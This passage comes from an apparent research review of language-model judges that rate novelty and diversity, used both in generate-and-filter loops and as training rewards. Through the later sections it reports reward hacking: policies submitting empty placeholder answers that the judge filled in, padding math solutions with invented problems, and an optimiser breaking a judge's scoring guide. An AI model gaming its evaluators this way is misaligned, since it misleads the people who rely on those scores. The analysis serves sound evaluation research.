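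Repeated scoring also breaks ties. In a test on 500 prompts, averaging five scores per answer reduced ties for first place from 99% of prompts to 29%, and the judge picked the best answer 51.4% of the time instead of 48.4%. When the judge scored every answer once and rescored only the top two when they were close, it picked the best answer 51.0% of the time, with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

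The choice of judge mattered at least as much as the format. When five judges scored answers separately on the same prompts, the share of the possible gain they achieved ranged from 19% for Llama 3.3 70B to 69% for GPT-5.2.

### What each format measures

A judge that does well in one format may do less well in another. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built pairs of conversations between a user and an assistant and planted a single flaw in one conversation of each pair, such as the assistant contradicting something it had said earlier. Twenty-one judges assessed the same 100 pairs both by comparing the two conversations and by scoring each separately from 1 to 10.

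The two formats produced broadly similar rankings of the judges, with a rank correlation of 0.81, but they ordered roughly one in six pairs of judges differently. The small sample probably isn't the main reason for these differences, because rankings based on a random tenth of the comparison results still correlated at more than 0.95 with the full ranking.

Tang and colleagues say that comparison tests whether a judge can tell two conversations apart, while separate scoring tests whether its scores are calibrated without anything to compare against. But the experiment could not check calibration directly, because nobody knew what score each conversation deserved. It could check whether a judge's standard was steady enough across two separate calls to give the flawed conversation a lower score.

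Separate scores also show how far apart a judge rates two conversations, whereas a pairwise comparison shows only which one it rates higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the better conversation more than 4 points higher on average, while the gap was less than 1 point for the three weakest judges.

### When each format is worth its cost

For a large set of ideas, it makes sense to start by scoring each one separately. This needs few calls to the judge, and the scores can be used to decide whether any idea is good enough. If the scores are too high, a sample of ideas labelled by humans can be used to correct the cut-off for much less than the cost of a tournament. If the scores are noisy, the judge can score each idea several times.

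Direct comparison is most useful when only a few candidates remain and their scores are tied. To check whether it helps, a researcher can have both the judge and experts choose between the candidates in a sample of tied pairs. The extra calls are worthwhile only if the judge agrees with the experts clearly more than half the time, which is the rate expected from a coin toss. Landesberg's judge easily passed such a test on chatbot answers, but the judges of research questions agreed with experts less often than a coin toss would have. The check is especially important when the candidates come from different sources or differ in style, because those differences can determine the judge's choice.

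A judge can also combine the two formats. To choose from 100 ideas, it could score each one three times and then compare the top five with each other in both orders, which would take 320 calls. Seven rounds of a Swiss tournament would take 350 calls if the judge saw each pair once, or 700 if it saw each pair in both orders. The final comparisons would still need to pass the test on tied pairs.

A full tournament makes sense only if single verdicts are accurate and people need a ranking rather than a decision about which ideas are good enough. Scoring in groups suits a first pass through a very large set of ideas, and the scoring should preferably be repeated with new groups and a new order each time. If a judge does poorly in every format, money is usually better spent on a stronger judge or more expert labels than on more comparisons.

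## Systems that grade their own ideas while they run

Some AI systems use a judge's scores, comparisons or tournaments to decide what to work on next. The judge is often the same model that wrote the candidates, and the system works in a loop:

1. A model writes a candidate, such as a story, a program or a hypothesis, usually with earlier candidates in its prompt.
2. A judge decides whether the candidate is new, interesting or good.
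3. The system keeps the candidate or discards it.
4. The model builds its next candidates on the ones that the system kept.

The models' weights don't change, but the judge still shapes the results, because later candidates descend from the ones it accepted.

To find out whether the judge helps, a researcher has to run the system without it or test some of the ideas it rejected, because results for the kept ideas don't show how the rejected ones would have done. Suppose a judge keeps 20 of 100 hypotheses, and laboratory tests confirm 12 of the 20 (60%). The judge was useful if tests would have confirmed 16 of the 80 rejected hypotheses (20%), made no difference if they would have confirmed 48 (60%), and did harm if they would have confirmed 64 (80%).

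### Filling a grid with stories

Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, built an early system of this kind for creative writing. In one task, the system writes varied stories about a spy and a politician and keeps them in a row of 20 bins that runs from romance to horror. It puts stories from the bins into a prompt, and a language model writes a new one. A judge model then assesses whether the new story is good and on topic, and whether it is romance or horror. The system uses the probabilities of the judge's possible answers to give the story a quality score and a bin. The story goes into its bin if the bin is empty or holds a lower-scoring story, which it replaces. The system repeats this process 2,000 times.

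Bradley and colleagues compared this search with several simpler methods. The search did significantly better than all of them on the judge's scores, summed over the bins. Six readers, all co-authors or colleagues, then rated a sample of the texts without knowing which method had produced them. The table gives their average quality rating and a combined score for quality and variety, which used the categories the readers themselves recognised.

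| Method | Readers' quality rating (1–5) | Readers' quality and variety |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt every time, no search | 4.13 | 0.767 |
| Search that keeps the 100 highest-scoring texts | 3.53 | 0.650 |
| Grid search that starts from hand-written examples | 3.90 | 0.772 |
| Grid search that starts without examples | 2.23 | 0.383 |

Readers saw almost no difference between the grid search and a fixed prompt. Their measure had three categories where the judge's had 20 bins, so it could have missed finer differences. Each row also covers only 15 texts, so the smaller gaps could be chance. These limits are less likely to explain the last row, where the judge scored the search without examples about as highly as the search with them, but readers rated its texts far lower. Bradley and colleagues suspect that the search had found unusual texts that the judge overrated.

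The judge was better at sorting texts than at rating them. Its category labels matched a reader's 73% of the time, as often as two readers' labels matched each other, and 82% of the time when both readers agreed. Its quality scores rose with the readers' ratings over most of the range, but not among texts that scored between 0.995 and 1. This could be partly because scores in such a narrow range hardly differ. Bradley and colleagues suspect reward hacking, through phrasings that the judge scores highly but readers don't. A search that replaces a text only with a higher-scoring one keeps pushing its texts into this range.

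The judge still did better than embedding distance, an automatic measure. Bradley and colleagues replaced the judge with embedding distance in four versions of the search, and readers rated the resulting texts lower each time. The highest-scoring texts had become near-copies of the phrase used for comparison, "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods".

In another experiment, GPT-4 both wrote and judged poems. An improved version of the search got good scores, but they were about the same as the scores from simply asking GPT-4 for a good poem in a randomly chosen genre and tone each time.

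### Choosing tasks worth learning

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) used a judge to choose practice tasks for an agent in Crafter, a simple game like Minecraft. The agent's weights change, but its reward comes from the game, and the judge only influences which tasks it practises.

The researchers mixed 15 useful tasks with 1,023 impossible ones and 90 repetitive ones, such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood. The basic system favours tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing, which steers it away from the impossible tasks but not the repetitive ones. GPT-3, the judge, was given a list of what the agent could already do and labelled the other tasks interesting or boring. The system then made the boring tasks a thousand times less likely to come up.

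Over ten runs of each version, the agent learned a median of 82 tasks with the judge and 55 without it. Of the 15 useful tasks, it learned a median of 14 with the judge and 9 without it. A version with perfect labels did about equally well, so a better judge could have added little.

This is good evidence that the filter was useful, but the researchers had decided which tasks counted as interesting. The boring tasks were repeats of the useful ones or, in later tests, combinations and rewordings of them. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-3 could recognise redundant tasks, but not that its judgements of what is interesting match people's when the tasks really differ. Zhang and colleagues also expect that these judgements would stop being a good guide if someone trained a task generator to score well on them.

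A successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), had a model invent new tasks for a simulated robot and write the code for them. A judge compared each new task with the most similar earlier ones and discarded it if it wasn't interestingly different. The tasks became less varied when the researchers removed both the judge and the request for interesting tasks in the generator's prompt, so either change could be responsible. The prompt may have mattered more, since the judge rejected only one of 23 tasks in one shorter run.

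Faldor and colleagues also measured progress by counting the learned tasks that a model judged interesting. The full system scored higher than the version without the judge, but the score depends on a model's judgement of what is interesting. A study with 50 people checked whether the system correctly detected that the robot had completed a task, not whether the tasks were interesting.

### Discarding near-copies of programs

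*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes a system that improves computer programs by having language models propose changes and then running the results. Running near-copies wastes time, so before running a new program, the system compares its embedding with those of earlier programs. If the similarity exceeds 0.95, a judge decides whether the new program is meaningfully different.

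This filter was tested on the problem of packing 26 circles into a square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Rejecting every program with a similarity score above 0.95 produced much better results than using no filter. Adding the language model judge brought only "marginal improvements".

The judge had little room to help, because it could only keep programs that the embedding filter would have rejected. Keeping them is valuable when a small edit, such as changing one important number, has a large effect. Such edits may have been rare on this problem, so the small gain doesn't mean that the judge's verdicts were wrong.

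The judge's mistakes also do limited damage in this system. They can waste a run or lose a promising program, but they can't inflate the final result, because that comes from measuring the circles.

### Ranking research ideas

Systems that propose research ideas usually have no such measurement while they run. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes machine-learning research from idea to finished paper. While forming an idea, the model searches a literature database and judges whether the idea is new.

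The system proposed about 40 ideas for a workshop on negative results. People chose three of them, let the system carry out each one several times, and submitted the best paper on each. The workshop's reviewers accepted one of the three, with scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. Workshops typically accept 60% to 80% of submissions.

This result doesn't show whether the novelty check worked, because people had chosen the ideas and the reviewers mainly valued the paper's clear account of a method that failed. When Sternlicht and colleagues tested a novelty checker from the same project, it did worse than a plain prompt. Yamada and colleagues also found problems in the accepted paper that the system's own checks had missed. The paper left out key references, and about 57% of the test data appeared to overlap with the training data.

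Google's Co-Scientist relies more heavily on a judge. Its agents, all based on Gemini models, propose hypotheses, review them, rank them by Elo in a tournament and revise them (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*). In later rounds, the agents use information about which hypotheses won and lost.

On 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses rose steadily as the system ran. The ratings would rise if the hypotheses were getting better, but also if the system was learning to produce what the judge rates highly. Gottweis and colleagues note that the ratings aren't based on any independent ground truth.

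Experts ranked Co-Scientist's output against that of three ordinary models on only 11 goals, which they had set themselves. Co-Scientist's average rank was 2.36, where 1 is best. Random rankings would average 2.5, typically varying by about 0.3 with so few goals. Co-Scientist had the highest average novelty rating, 3.64 out of 5, but the rankings are too close to chance to confirm the improvement that the Elo ratings suggest.

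The laboratory results are more impressive, but they don't show how much of the success came from the tournament and how much from the experts who chose which candidates to test. For a type of leukaemia, cancer specialists chose five of the 30 top-ranked drug candidates, and three of the five inhibited the cancer cells. In a second test, which excluded drugs already shown in the laboratory to act against the disease, experts chose three candidates and one worked. To separate the two contributions, experts could choose from a mixture of high-ranked and low-ranked candidates without seeing the ranks.

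In a more direct test of the ranking, microbiologists asked Co-Scientist how certain genetic elements spread between species of bacteria, a question they had already answered in unpublished work. The system's top-ranked hypothesis matched their answer. So the tournament can rank the right hypothesis first, but one case isn't enough to tell how often it does.

A more recent system, *CytoCoScientist* (2026), uses patient data to test the hypotheses it selects. In each round, a model compares hypotheses in pairs on four criteria, one of which combines novelty with testability, and the system selects the top four. It records what each one predicts before testing it, which guards against adjusting a hypothesis to fit the results. But because the system tests only the hypotheses it selects, the results can't show whether the rejected ones would have done worse. Testing one randomly chosen reject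 in each round as well would begin to answer that. Patient data can also show only whether a hypothesis is right, not whether it is new.

### Does a model favour its own ideas?

In 2024 Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported that models score their own text higher than other text that people consider equally good. Models that were better at recognising their own text favoured it more strongly. In 2025 Li and colleagues described a related problem, "preference leakage", in which a judge favours models that were trained on its output.

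In a loop, self-preference matters mainly when candidates come from different sources. Gottweis and colleagues entered experts' best guesses for 15 research goals in the same tournament as Co-Scientist's hypotheses, which eventually earned higher ratings than the experts' guesses. A Gemini-based judge decided the matches, so self-preference could have contributed to this result. In Bao and colleagues' study, judges also rated models' hypotheses as more novel than human ones.

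In a useful check, Gottweis and colleagues compared Co-Scientist's output only with that of the three ordinary models, one of which was OpenAI's. All four judges, two from Google and two from OpenAI, ranked Co-Scientist's output highest. Any preference Gemini models have for their own text can't explain the OpenAI judges' rankings, but all four judges could still share a bias, such as one toward detailed proposals.

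Measurements of self-preference can also depend on the prompt. In Sternlicht and colleagues' study, changing the prompt greatly altered how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred Claude Opus 4.5's ideas to its own, so a test with only one prompt could mislead researchers about whether a model favours itself.

### Writing for the judge

A system that repeatedly revises its work and keeps what scores higher can raise its scores without improving the work. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports several months of experience with systems that review contracts and computer code. In these systems, a model called the optimiser rewrites an agent's instructions, and the versions that score higher are kept. The paper doesn't cover novelty, but its systems use the same loop of revising and scoring as systems that grade their own ideas.

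In one case, a judge compared the agent's explanations of problems in contracts with explanations by human reviewers. The optimiser changed the agent's instructions so that every explanation began with a standard passage full of terms the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at finding problems. The size of the increase is uncertain because the two figures may cover different cases. No test set had more than 19 cases, so if both figures come from a single set, 23.1% must mean 3 out of 13, and 80.0% of 13 isn't a whole number.

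The optimiser also replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder, so the judge stopped returning scores. The scoring program filled each gap with a default score of 3 out of 5. Because a constant 3 was closer to the human scores than the judge had been, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken prompt.

Tuning a judge on a few examples can likewise make it look more reliable than it is. Wahi tuned a judge of code quality on 15 folders of code that engineers had scored, and it matched their scores on 80% of them. On the full set of 54 folders, it matched the reference scores on only 51.9%. If the 54 included the original 15 and the judge still matched 12 of those, it matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%. But engineers had scored only the 15, and a model tuned to imitate them had scored the rest. Some of the drop may therefore come from errors in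 that model's scores, and the 51.9% doesn't measure agreement with people.

Wahi's improved system has a model review each proposed change, then reruns the tests to see whether the change helped. Over about 50 rounds, the system reversed six changes that the model had approved, based on their test results. One of them had lowered the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. These reports come from one author's experience with one family of models, so they show that such failures happen but not how common they are.

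Self-revision can cause the same problem even without an optimiser. In 2024 Jane Pan and colleagues had models revise essays repeatedly in response to a model judge's feedback. The judge's scores rose, but human ratings did not. The size of the gap depended partly on how much context the writer and the judge shared. Wahi's system carries a similar risk. Its optimiser keeps a record of the reviewer's objections and gets up to three attempts, so a change could pass on the third attempt because it suits the reviewer better, without being an improvement.

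Scores can also rise by luck, as in the winner's curse that Hu and Tang measured. When a judge supplies the scores, asking it to score the final text again helps to distinguish luck from the judge's taste, because a score that was high by luck will tend to fall. A text that suits the judge's taste will keep its high score, so human readers or a judge with different biases are needed to detect that.

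## Training runs that reward judged novelty or diversity

Unlike using a judge only to filter ideas, training on its judgements changes the policy's weights, so the policy keeps the rewarded behaviour even after the judge is removed. Published studies vary in how strictly they separate the final scoring from the reward, and some of the largest reported gains in diversity were measured with a metric much like the one in the reward.

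### Rewarding rare approaches in mathematics

Varied solutions are useful when a model makes several attempts at a problem. Lee and colleagues had a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, write 16 solutions to each problem and took the most common answer. That answer was right on 58% of the problems when all 16 solutions followed one approach suggested by GPT-5.2, and on 65% when they covered four approaches. But training a model for correct answers usually makes its solutions less varied, so Lee and colleagues added a reward for variety.

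They trained Qwen2.5-3B on the MATH problems for 100 steps. The policy wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a judge, the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, sorted the correct ones into groups that shared an approach. Lee and colleagues tried three formulas for each correct solution's bonus, where n is the number of solutions in its group. If all eight solutions are correct and form groups of six, one and one, the bonuses are:

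| Bonus | Each of the six | Each of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 0.17 | 1 |
| 1/√n | 0.41 | 1 |
| √(3/(n + 2)), a smoothed version | 0.61 | 1 |

With 1/n, the bonuses add up to the number of groups, here three, however the solutions are spread among them. With 1/√n, the total is higher when the solutions are spread more evenly. It is 4.45 for groups of six, one and one, and 4.88 for groups of three, three and two.

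The three formulas differ but often have the same effect. Standard GRPO rescales the eight rewards, so in this example each of the six common solutions gets an advantage of −0.58 and each of the two rare ones gets +1.73, whichever formula supplies the bonus and whatever its weight. The choice of formula matters only when the eight solutions earn three or more different rewards, for instance because some of them are wrong. It is therefore not surprising that the three formulas led to similar results.

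The same arithmetic magnifies the judge's mistakes. Suppose all eight solutions use one approach, but the judge wrongly puts one in a group of its own. That solution gets an advantage of +2.65, more than a truly rare solution got in the example above. On a problem with only one workable approach, the bonus can reward only such mistakes. This may have happened often, since most MATH problems failed Lee and colleagues' filter, which selected problems with several workable approaches.

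### Did the policy game the judge?

After training, the Qwen judge used during training and GPT-5.2 each estimated how many approaches a sample of 16 correct solutions would contain. GPT-5.2 was a held-out judge that had agreed well with people on pairs of ordinary solutions.

| Training | GPT-5.2 (held-out) | Qwen (in-loop) | GPT-5.2 minus Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.302 | 2.031 | +0.271 |
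| Correctness only | 1.786 | 1.702 | +0.084 |
| Correctness and 1/√n | 1.426 | 1.657 | −0.231 |
| Correctness and smoothed bonus | 1.499 | 1.786 | −0.287 |
| Correctness and 1/n | 1.492 | 1.708 | −0.216 |

Training for correctness alone reduced the number of approaches the policy used. According to GPT-5.2, all three policies that received the bonus used even fewer.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the policy learned to exploit the Qwen judge's preferences. The evidence is that, in the run with 1/√n, GPT-5.2's count fell 38% from its starting value while Qwen's fell only 18%. If the policy lost as many approaches as GPT-5.2's count indicates, something else in its solutions must have kept Qwen's count up. The in-loop scores alone would not show this, because they differ from the correctness-only run's score by only −0.05, +0.08 and +0.01, and a policy that had found a powerful loophole would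 have scored much higher.

The low held-out counts are unlikely to be due to chance. When Lee and colleagues repeated the correctness-only run with three random seeds, GPT-5.2's counts averaged 1.71, with a standard deviation of 0.09. The counts for the three runs with the bonus were 2.3 to 3.1 standard deviations below that average. They didn't repeat the bonus runs with other seeds, but the three bonus formulas are similar enough for the runs to serve as rough repeats of one another.

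A stronger objection is that two judges can disagree this much about a policy that never trained on either one's verdicts. Lee and colleagues also trained a policy with a bonus for using different words, which involved no judge. GPT-5.2 counted 1.52 approaches in its solutions, and Claude Sonnet 5 counted 1.76. That gap is about as large as those between GPT-5.2 and Qwen in the table's last three rows. A change in writing style may make GPT-5.2 group together solutions that another judge counts separately. Claude's counts for the three policies trained with the judge's bonus would help check this, but the published tables don't include them.

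Gaming is still the most likely explanation, since the judges diverged in the same direction in all three runs. People could check this by labelling pairs of solutions from these policies, which would show whether GPT-5.2 or Qwen judges them correctly. Either way, neither judge found a clear increase in the number of approaches over the correctness-only run. The experiment covers only one small model, so a larger policy or a better in-loop judge might give a different result.

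The bonus did not reduce accuracy. On OlympiadBench, a set of harder problems, the three policies solved 29.4% to 29.7% of problems on a single try, compared with 27.8% for the correctness-only policy. With 32 tries, they solved 64.3% to 66.2%, compared with 64.4%.

### Rewards for different words and embeddings

A reward based on an automatic measure avoids a judge's preferences, but the policy can exploit the measure instead. Lee and colleagues tested three such rewards. The first favoured solutions that shared few words with the others, the second favoured solutions with equations that no other solution contained, and the third was DQO's reward for spread-out embeddings. GPT-5.2, which played no part in these rewards, counted the approaches. The averages over three runs each were 1.61, 1.75 and 1.69, too close to the 1.71 for correctness-only training to show any effect. In single runs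 with a 7-billion-parameter model, all three rewards led to fewer approaches (1.51 to 1.57) than correctness-only training (1.76).

The policy did respond to these rewards. Between steps 25 and 100 of the run that rewarded different words, the wording of its solutions became more varied, but 81% of that increase came from pairs of solutions that used the same approach, so the policy had mostly learned to write the same solution in more ways.

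Chen and colleagues, who developed DQO, found a cruder way to exploit a diversity reward. Their measure is the determinant of a table of similarities between the answers' embeddings. For two answers with cosine similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 0 for identical answers and 1 for unrelated ones. For a larger set, a single exact copy brings it down to 0. An average of distances is more forgiving. Two copies each of two unrelated answers have an average distance of 0.67, compared with 1 for four unrelated answers, though they contain only two ideas. (In training, Chen and colleagues add a constant to the table's diagonal, so that near-copies lower the reward without making it infinitely negative.)

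In a small experiment, Chen and colleagues trained models to recommend a city to visit and sampled 100 answers from each. The model trained only for quality chose Tokyo 97 times. With a reward for average distance, New Orleans and Asheville made up 85 of the answers. With a reward for the determinant, the model named eleven cities, but three of them made up 86 of the answers.

On school-level mathematics problems, the quality reward at first checked only the final answer. The policy learned to solve the problem correctly and then add unrelated text, such as a second problem about the last digit of a sum of powers. The added text couldn't reduce the reward for correctness, and it made the answers' embeddings differ more from one another.

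Chen and colleagues tried to fix this by multiplying the diversity reward by the similarity between the response and the question. The policy then added text that only looked relevant. In one response, it correctly worked out how long Bobby spent on lunches and breaks, then made up another problem about walking Bobby's dog. The padding stopped when the researchers replaced the answer check with a reward model that scored the whole response.

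With that reward, DQO's accuracy on a single try was 76.3%, about the same as the 76.8% from ordinary GRPO. The chance that at least one of ten answers was right rose from 87.9% to 91.2%. For open-ended tasks, the reward model that judged quality in training also supplied the final quality scores, so those scores can't show whether the policy was exploiting flaws in the reward model. Diversity was scored using word-overlap measures, GPT-4o mini and human raters. The human raters usually noticed the extra variety, but Lee and colleagues' runs suggest that in mathematics this variety doesn't include different approaches to a problem.

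### A classifier trained on human labels

The run with the best results for both quality and diversity comes from *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. Its method, Darling, uses a small classifier trained on *NoveltyBench*'s human labels instead of prompting a judge. An answer's diversity score is the share of the other answers that the classifier labels as different from it. If eight answers fall into groups of six, one and one, each answer in the group of six scores 2/7 and the other two each score 1. Darling multiplies this score by a quality score from a separate reward model, so an unusual but poor answer still gets a low reward.

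The researchers trained two Llama models on 10,000 requests from real users:

| Model | Training | Distinct answers out of ten | Win rate for general quality | Creative-writing Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 5.28 | 31.9% | 636 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Quality only | 2.08 | 48.7% | 659 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Darling | 5.49 | 55.2% | 905 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 2.95 | 44.6% | 737 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Quality only | 2.31 | 73.3% | 1,261 |
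| Llama 3.3 70B | Darling | 4.26 | 80.4% | 1,531 |

Training for quality alone cut the smaller model's distinct answers by more than half, while Darling kept them at about the original level and raised quality further. Quality was scored by GPT-4o for the win rates, with a correction for length, and by Claude 3.7 Sonnet for creative writing, neither of which was used as a judge in training. Compared with models that had a similar overall rating, the smaller Darling model did best in Claude's scores for being interesting and original and for avoiding clichés. Claude was judging novelty directly here, though judges' scores for originality often differ from readers' opinions.

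The evidence for diversity is less independent of the reward. *NoveltyBench*'s own classifier counted the distinct answers, and it was trained on the same human labels as the classifier in the reward. Any error the two classifiers share, because of those labels or their similar design, would raise both the reward and the final score.

One published example suggests how this could happen. A user asked for a single online shop to look for a leather wallet and said they didn't need the reasoning. The untrained 70B model answered "Amazon" four times. The Darling model named Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with several reasons. Three shops are more useful than one, but the researchers describe even the two Bellroy recommendations as meaningfully distinct because the reasons differ. If the classifiers also label them as distinct, a policy can gain diversity credit by adding explanations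 the user didn't want.

Mathematics provides a better test, because a program checks the final answers and a policy can't raise its accuracy just by scoring well with a judge. For these runs, the classifier learned from labels by Llama 3.3 70B instead of people. On four sets of competition problems, Darling raised single-try accuracy over ordinary GRPO by an average of 3.5 percentage points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points for a 14-billion-parameter one. The share of problems solved at least once in 128 tries rose by 7.6 and 10.2 points, respectively. These gains show that the policy's attempts lead to correct answers on more problems, which is one of the main reasons for wanting variety, but they don't show that it uses more approaches.

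Lee and colleagues found no comparable gain. With 32 tries, their three policies scored between 0.1 points below and 1.8 points above the correctness-only policy. The two studies used different models, problems and numbers of tries, so it's hard to say why Darling did better.

Part of the reason may be how the two studies handled rewards that are nearly equal. GRPO's division by the standard deviation exaggerates small differences, and Darling leaves it out. When the researchers put the division back, the 8B model's distinct answers fell from 5.49 to 3.35. Adding diversity and quality instead of multiplying them lowered the number only to 5.23. The division should be less harmful when the quality reward reliably marks answers right or wrong, as in mathematics, but a grouping judge's errors can still make equal solutions look unequal.

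The researchers also replaced the classifier with a measure of how many four-word runs appeared in no other answer. On open-ended requests, this reward did about as well as Darling on quality but produced only 3.59 distinct answers. In mathematics, it gave slightly lower single-try accuracy than ordinary GRPO (22.5% against 23.4% for the 4B model), whereas the classifier raised accuracy to 26.9%. The policy trained with the four-word measure often switched to another language or commented on how difficult the problem was, which produced new runs of words without helping to solve it.

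### Setting a minimum quality

Another way to discourage useless variety is to give no diversity reward to answers below a minimum quality. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a method called MoDA that does this separately for each request. Before training, the original model writes five answers, and a reward model scores them. The threshold is

lowest score + α × (highest score − average score)

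where α sets how strict the threshold is. If the five scores are 2, 3, 3, 4 and 6, and α is 0.5, the threshold is 2 + 0.5 × (6 − 3.6) = 3.2. During training, an answer that scores 3 gets no credit for being different, while one that scores 4 does. The policy also loses reward for excessive length, for answering in the wrong language and for faulty formatting. These penalties target tricks like the language switching in the four-word experiment.

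The policy answers each request in six numbered roles, and the diversity reward for each answer is its embedding distance from the nearest of the other five. Using the nearest answer prevents one very unusual answer from making up for five similar ones. The roles have no descriptions, so the policy has to learn how "role 1" should differ from "role 2". Without a role, the model gives a single ordinary answer.

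The method scored 0.482 on a measure of embedding diversity, compared with 0.274 for the best version of a rival training method. Since the reward was also an embedding distance, this mainly shows that the model learned to do what it was rewarded for. A simpler test is easier to interpret. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the original model. Anyone can check this count, but it covers only one question and doesn't measure whether longer answers contain different ideas.

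Average scores on seven tests of general ability, such as mathematics and factual questions, rose by 10.3 percentage points over the original model. These tests have their own scoring rules, which don't use the diversity measure. The increase in variety therefore didn't come from a general loss of ability, the main danger the threshold and penalties were meant to prevent.

### Rewarding success at a game

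In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on the game Codenames, without judging creativity at all. One player gives a one-word clue and the others guess which words on the board it refers to. A good clue links words that don't obviously belong together. For example, "platform" could link "chair", "altar" and "stage".

When the policy gives a clue, a fixed copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash does the guessing. The reward is

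share of target words guessed − share of non-target words guessed − share of guesses that aren't on the board

If there are four target words and four others, and Gemini guesses three targets and one of the others, the reward is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. In the other half of the training examples, the policy itself guesses, and the reward depends only on the answer key.

The reward still depends on a language model, but the model plays the game instead of rating the clues, so a clue can't earn a high score by sounding creative. A policy could still learn associations that work for Gemini but would puzzle a person. Success at Codenames also isn't the same as novelty, because a predictable clue gets the full score if it picks out the right words.

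Deshpande and colleagues therefore tested the models on ten creativity benchmarks, none of which supplied the training reward. The 8-billion-parameter model improved on eight of them but did slightly worse on reasoning tests. Its gains were modest, and if each score were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, at least eight would rise about 5% of the time. The two smaller models became less creative and better at reasoning. The larger model's gains are a promising sign that a skill learned from a game can carry over to creative tasks, but it isn't yet clear that larger models reliably benefit.

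In 2025 Xiaolong Wei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Chinese greetings, using as the reward either a model trained on preferences from a group of AI agents or, more directly, a judge that followed written principles. Both rewards improved the greetings, but the judge's improved them more. The researchers compared the results mainly by automated evaluation, which they report agreed closely with human judgements.

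### Research ideas and the empty answer

Experts can assess research ideas more directly than embeddings can, but training needs far more judgements than experts can give. Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Debate as Reward*, looked for a question that a judge could answer more reliably than "Is this idea novel?". They collected papers accepted at two machine-learning conferences, keeping only those that first appeared after the policy's training data ended. A model extracted the research question behind each paper. The policy, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, was given only this research question and proposed an idea. The judge was also given the paper's abstract, and returned a reward of 1 if the idea matched the paper's main method and 0 if it didn't.

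This replaces a judgement of novelty with a judgement of similarity. It teaches the policy to propose the kind of idea that researchers had recently found worth publishing. But an original idea gets no reward if it differs from the one in the paper.

Salimi and colleagues tried more than fifty prompts for the judge, because the policy kept finding ways to earn rewards it didn't deserve. Some ideas were far too long, some were full of irrelevant detail, and others were vague and generic. In the most striking case, the policy stopped proposing ideas:

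1. Where the idea belonged, the policy wrote a placeholder such as "... your answer here ...".
2. While reasoning about this answer, the judge filled the gap with an idea of its own, based on the abstract in its prompt.
3. The judge compared its own idea with the abstract, found a match and gave the policy a reward of 1.

The average reward stayed near zero for six passes through the training data, then climbed almost to 1 by the eleventh. Salimi and colleagues read answers that had earned full marks, found that the rise was not the breakthrough it would appear to be on a training curve, and changed the judge.

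In the final version of the judge, two copies of a language model compare the idea with the abstract and discuss their assessments, and a third copy decides. Salimi and colleagues tested it on 177 ideas from earlier training runs, including some that had exploited a judge. Seven experts had labelled each idea by majority vote. They had labelled every idea this version accepted as a true match, compared with 85% of the ideas a single prompted judge accepted.

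The final judge achieved this by rejecting most ideas, including many true matches. It accepted only 30% of the true matches, whereas the single judge accepted 49%. The published figures imply that about 56 of the 177 ideas were true matches, so the final judge accepted about 17. With no errors in 17 acceptances, its true error rate could still be as high as 16%. Salimi and colleagues also used the same 177 ideas to choose among their many designs, so the winner's curse applies. However, panels with four and six discussing models also made no false acceptances, so luck is probably not the whole explanation. A more important limitation is that the test contains only exploits that earlier policies had found.

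In the final evaluation, Qwen 2.5 72B, which had no part in the reward, scored ideas for questions that the policy hadn't seen in training. Average novelty rose from 3.77 out of 5 for the original model to 4.14 for the trained one on one conference's questions, and from 3.42 to 4.06 on the other's. In direct comparisons, the judge also rated the trained model's ideas as much less feasible than the original model's. The judge belongs to the same model family as the policy and may share some of its biases.

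Experts in AI then rated ideas for 30 open research questions from PhD candidates, without knowing which system had written which idea. Their average ratings were:

| Model | Novelty | Feasibility | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.83 | 3.29 | 2.93 |
| Model trained to imitate published ideas | 3.11 | 2.82 | 2.94 |
| Model trained on the judge's rewards | 3.43 | 3.13 | 3.38 |

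The experts rated the trained model's ideas as more novel, more likely to answer the question, and only slightly less feasible. Their ratings are better evidence of inventiveness than any judge's score. The result also shows that training on a judge's verdicts can work after researchers have found and closed several loopholes.

The comparison favours the trained model in one respect, because it wrote ten ideas for each question and submitted the one it rated most novel, while the other two models in the table wrote only one. According to the separate judge, this selection made little difference, raising average novelty only from 4.14 to 4.28 on the first conference's questions. Most of the improvement that the experts saw therefore probably came from training, but to confirm this they would have to rate single ideas from the trained model, or the original model's best of ten.

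## How a policy finds a judge's weaknesses: controlled experiments and tested remedies

Researchers who train on novelty scores rarely know which of the rewarded ideas were new, so they can't see when a policy starts exploiting the judge's errors. The closest studies of this process use tasks with known answers, mostly in mathematics, or treat a stronger model's verdicts as the truth. Their judges assess correctness or general quality, not novelty.

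### Rewards for empty answers

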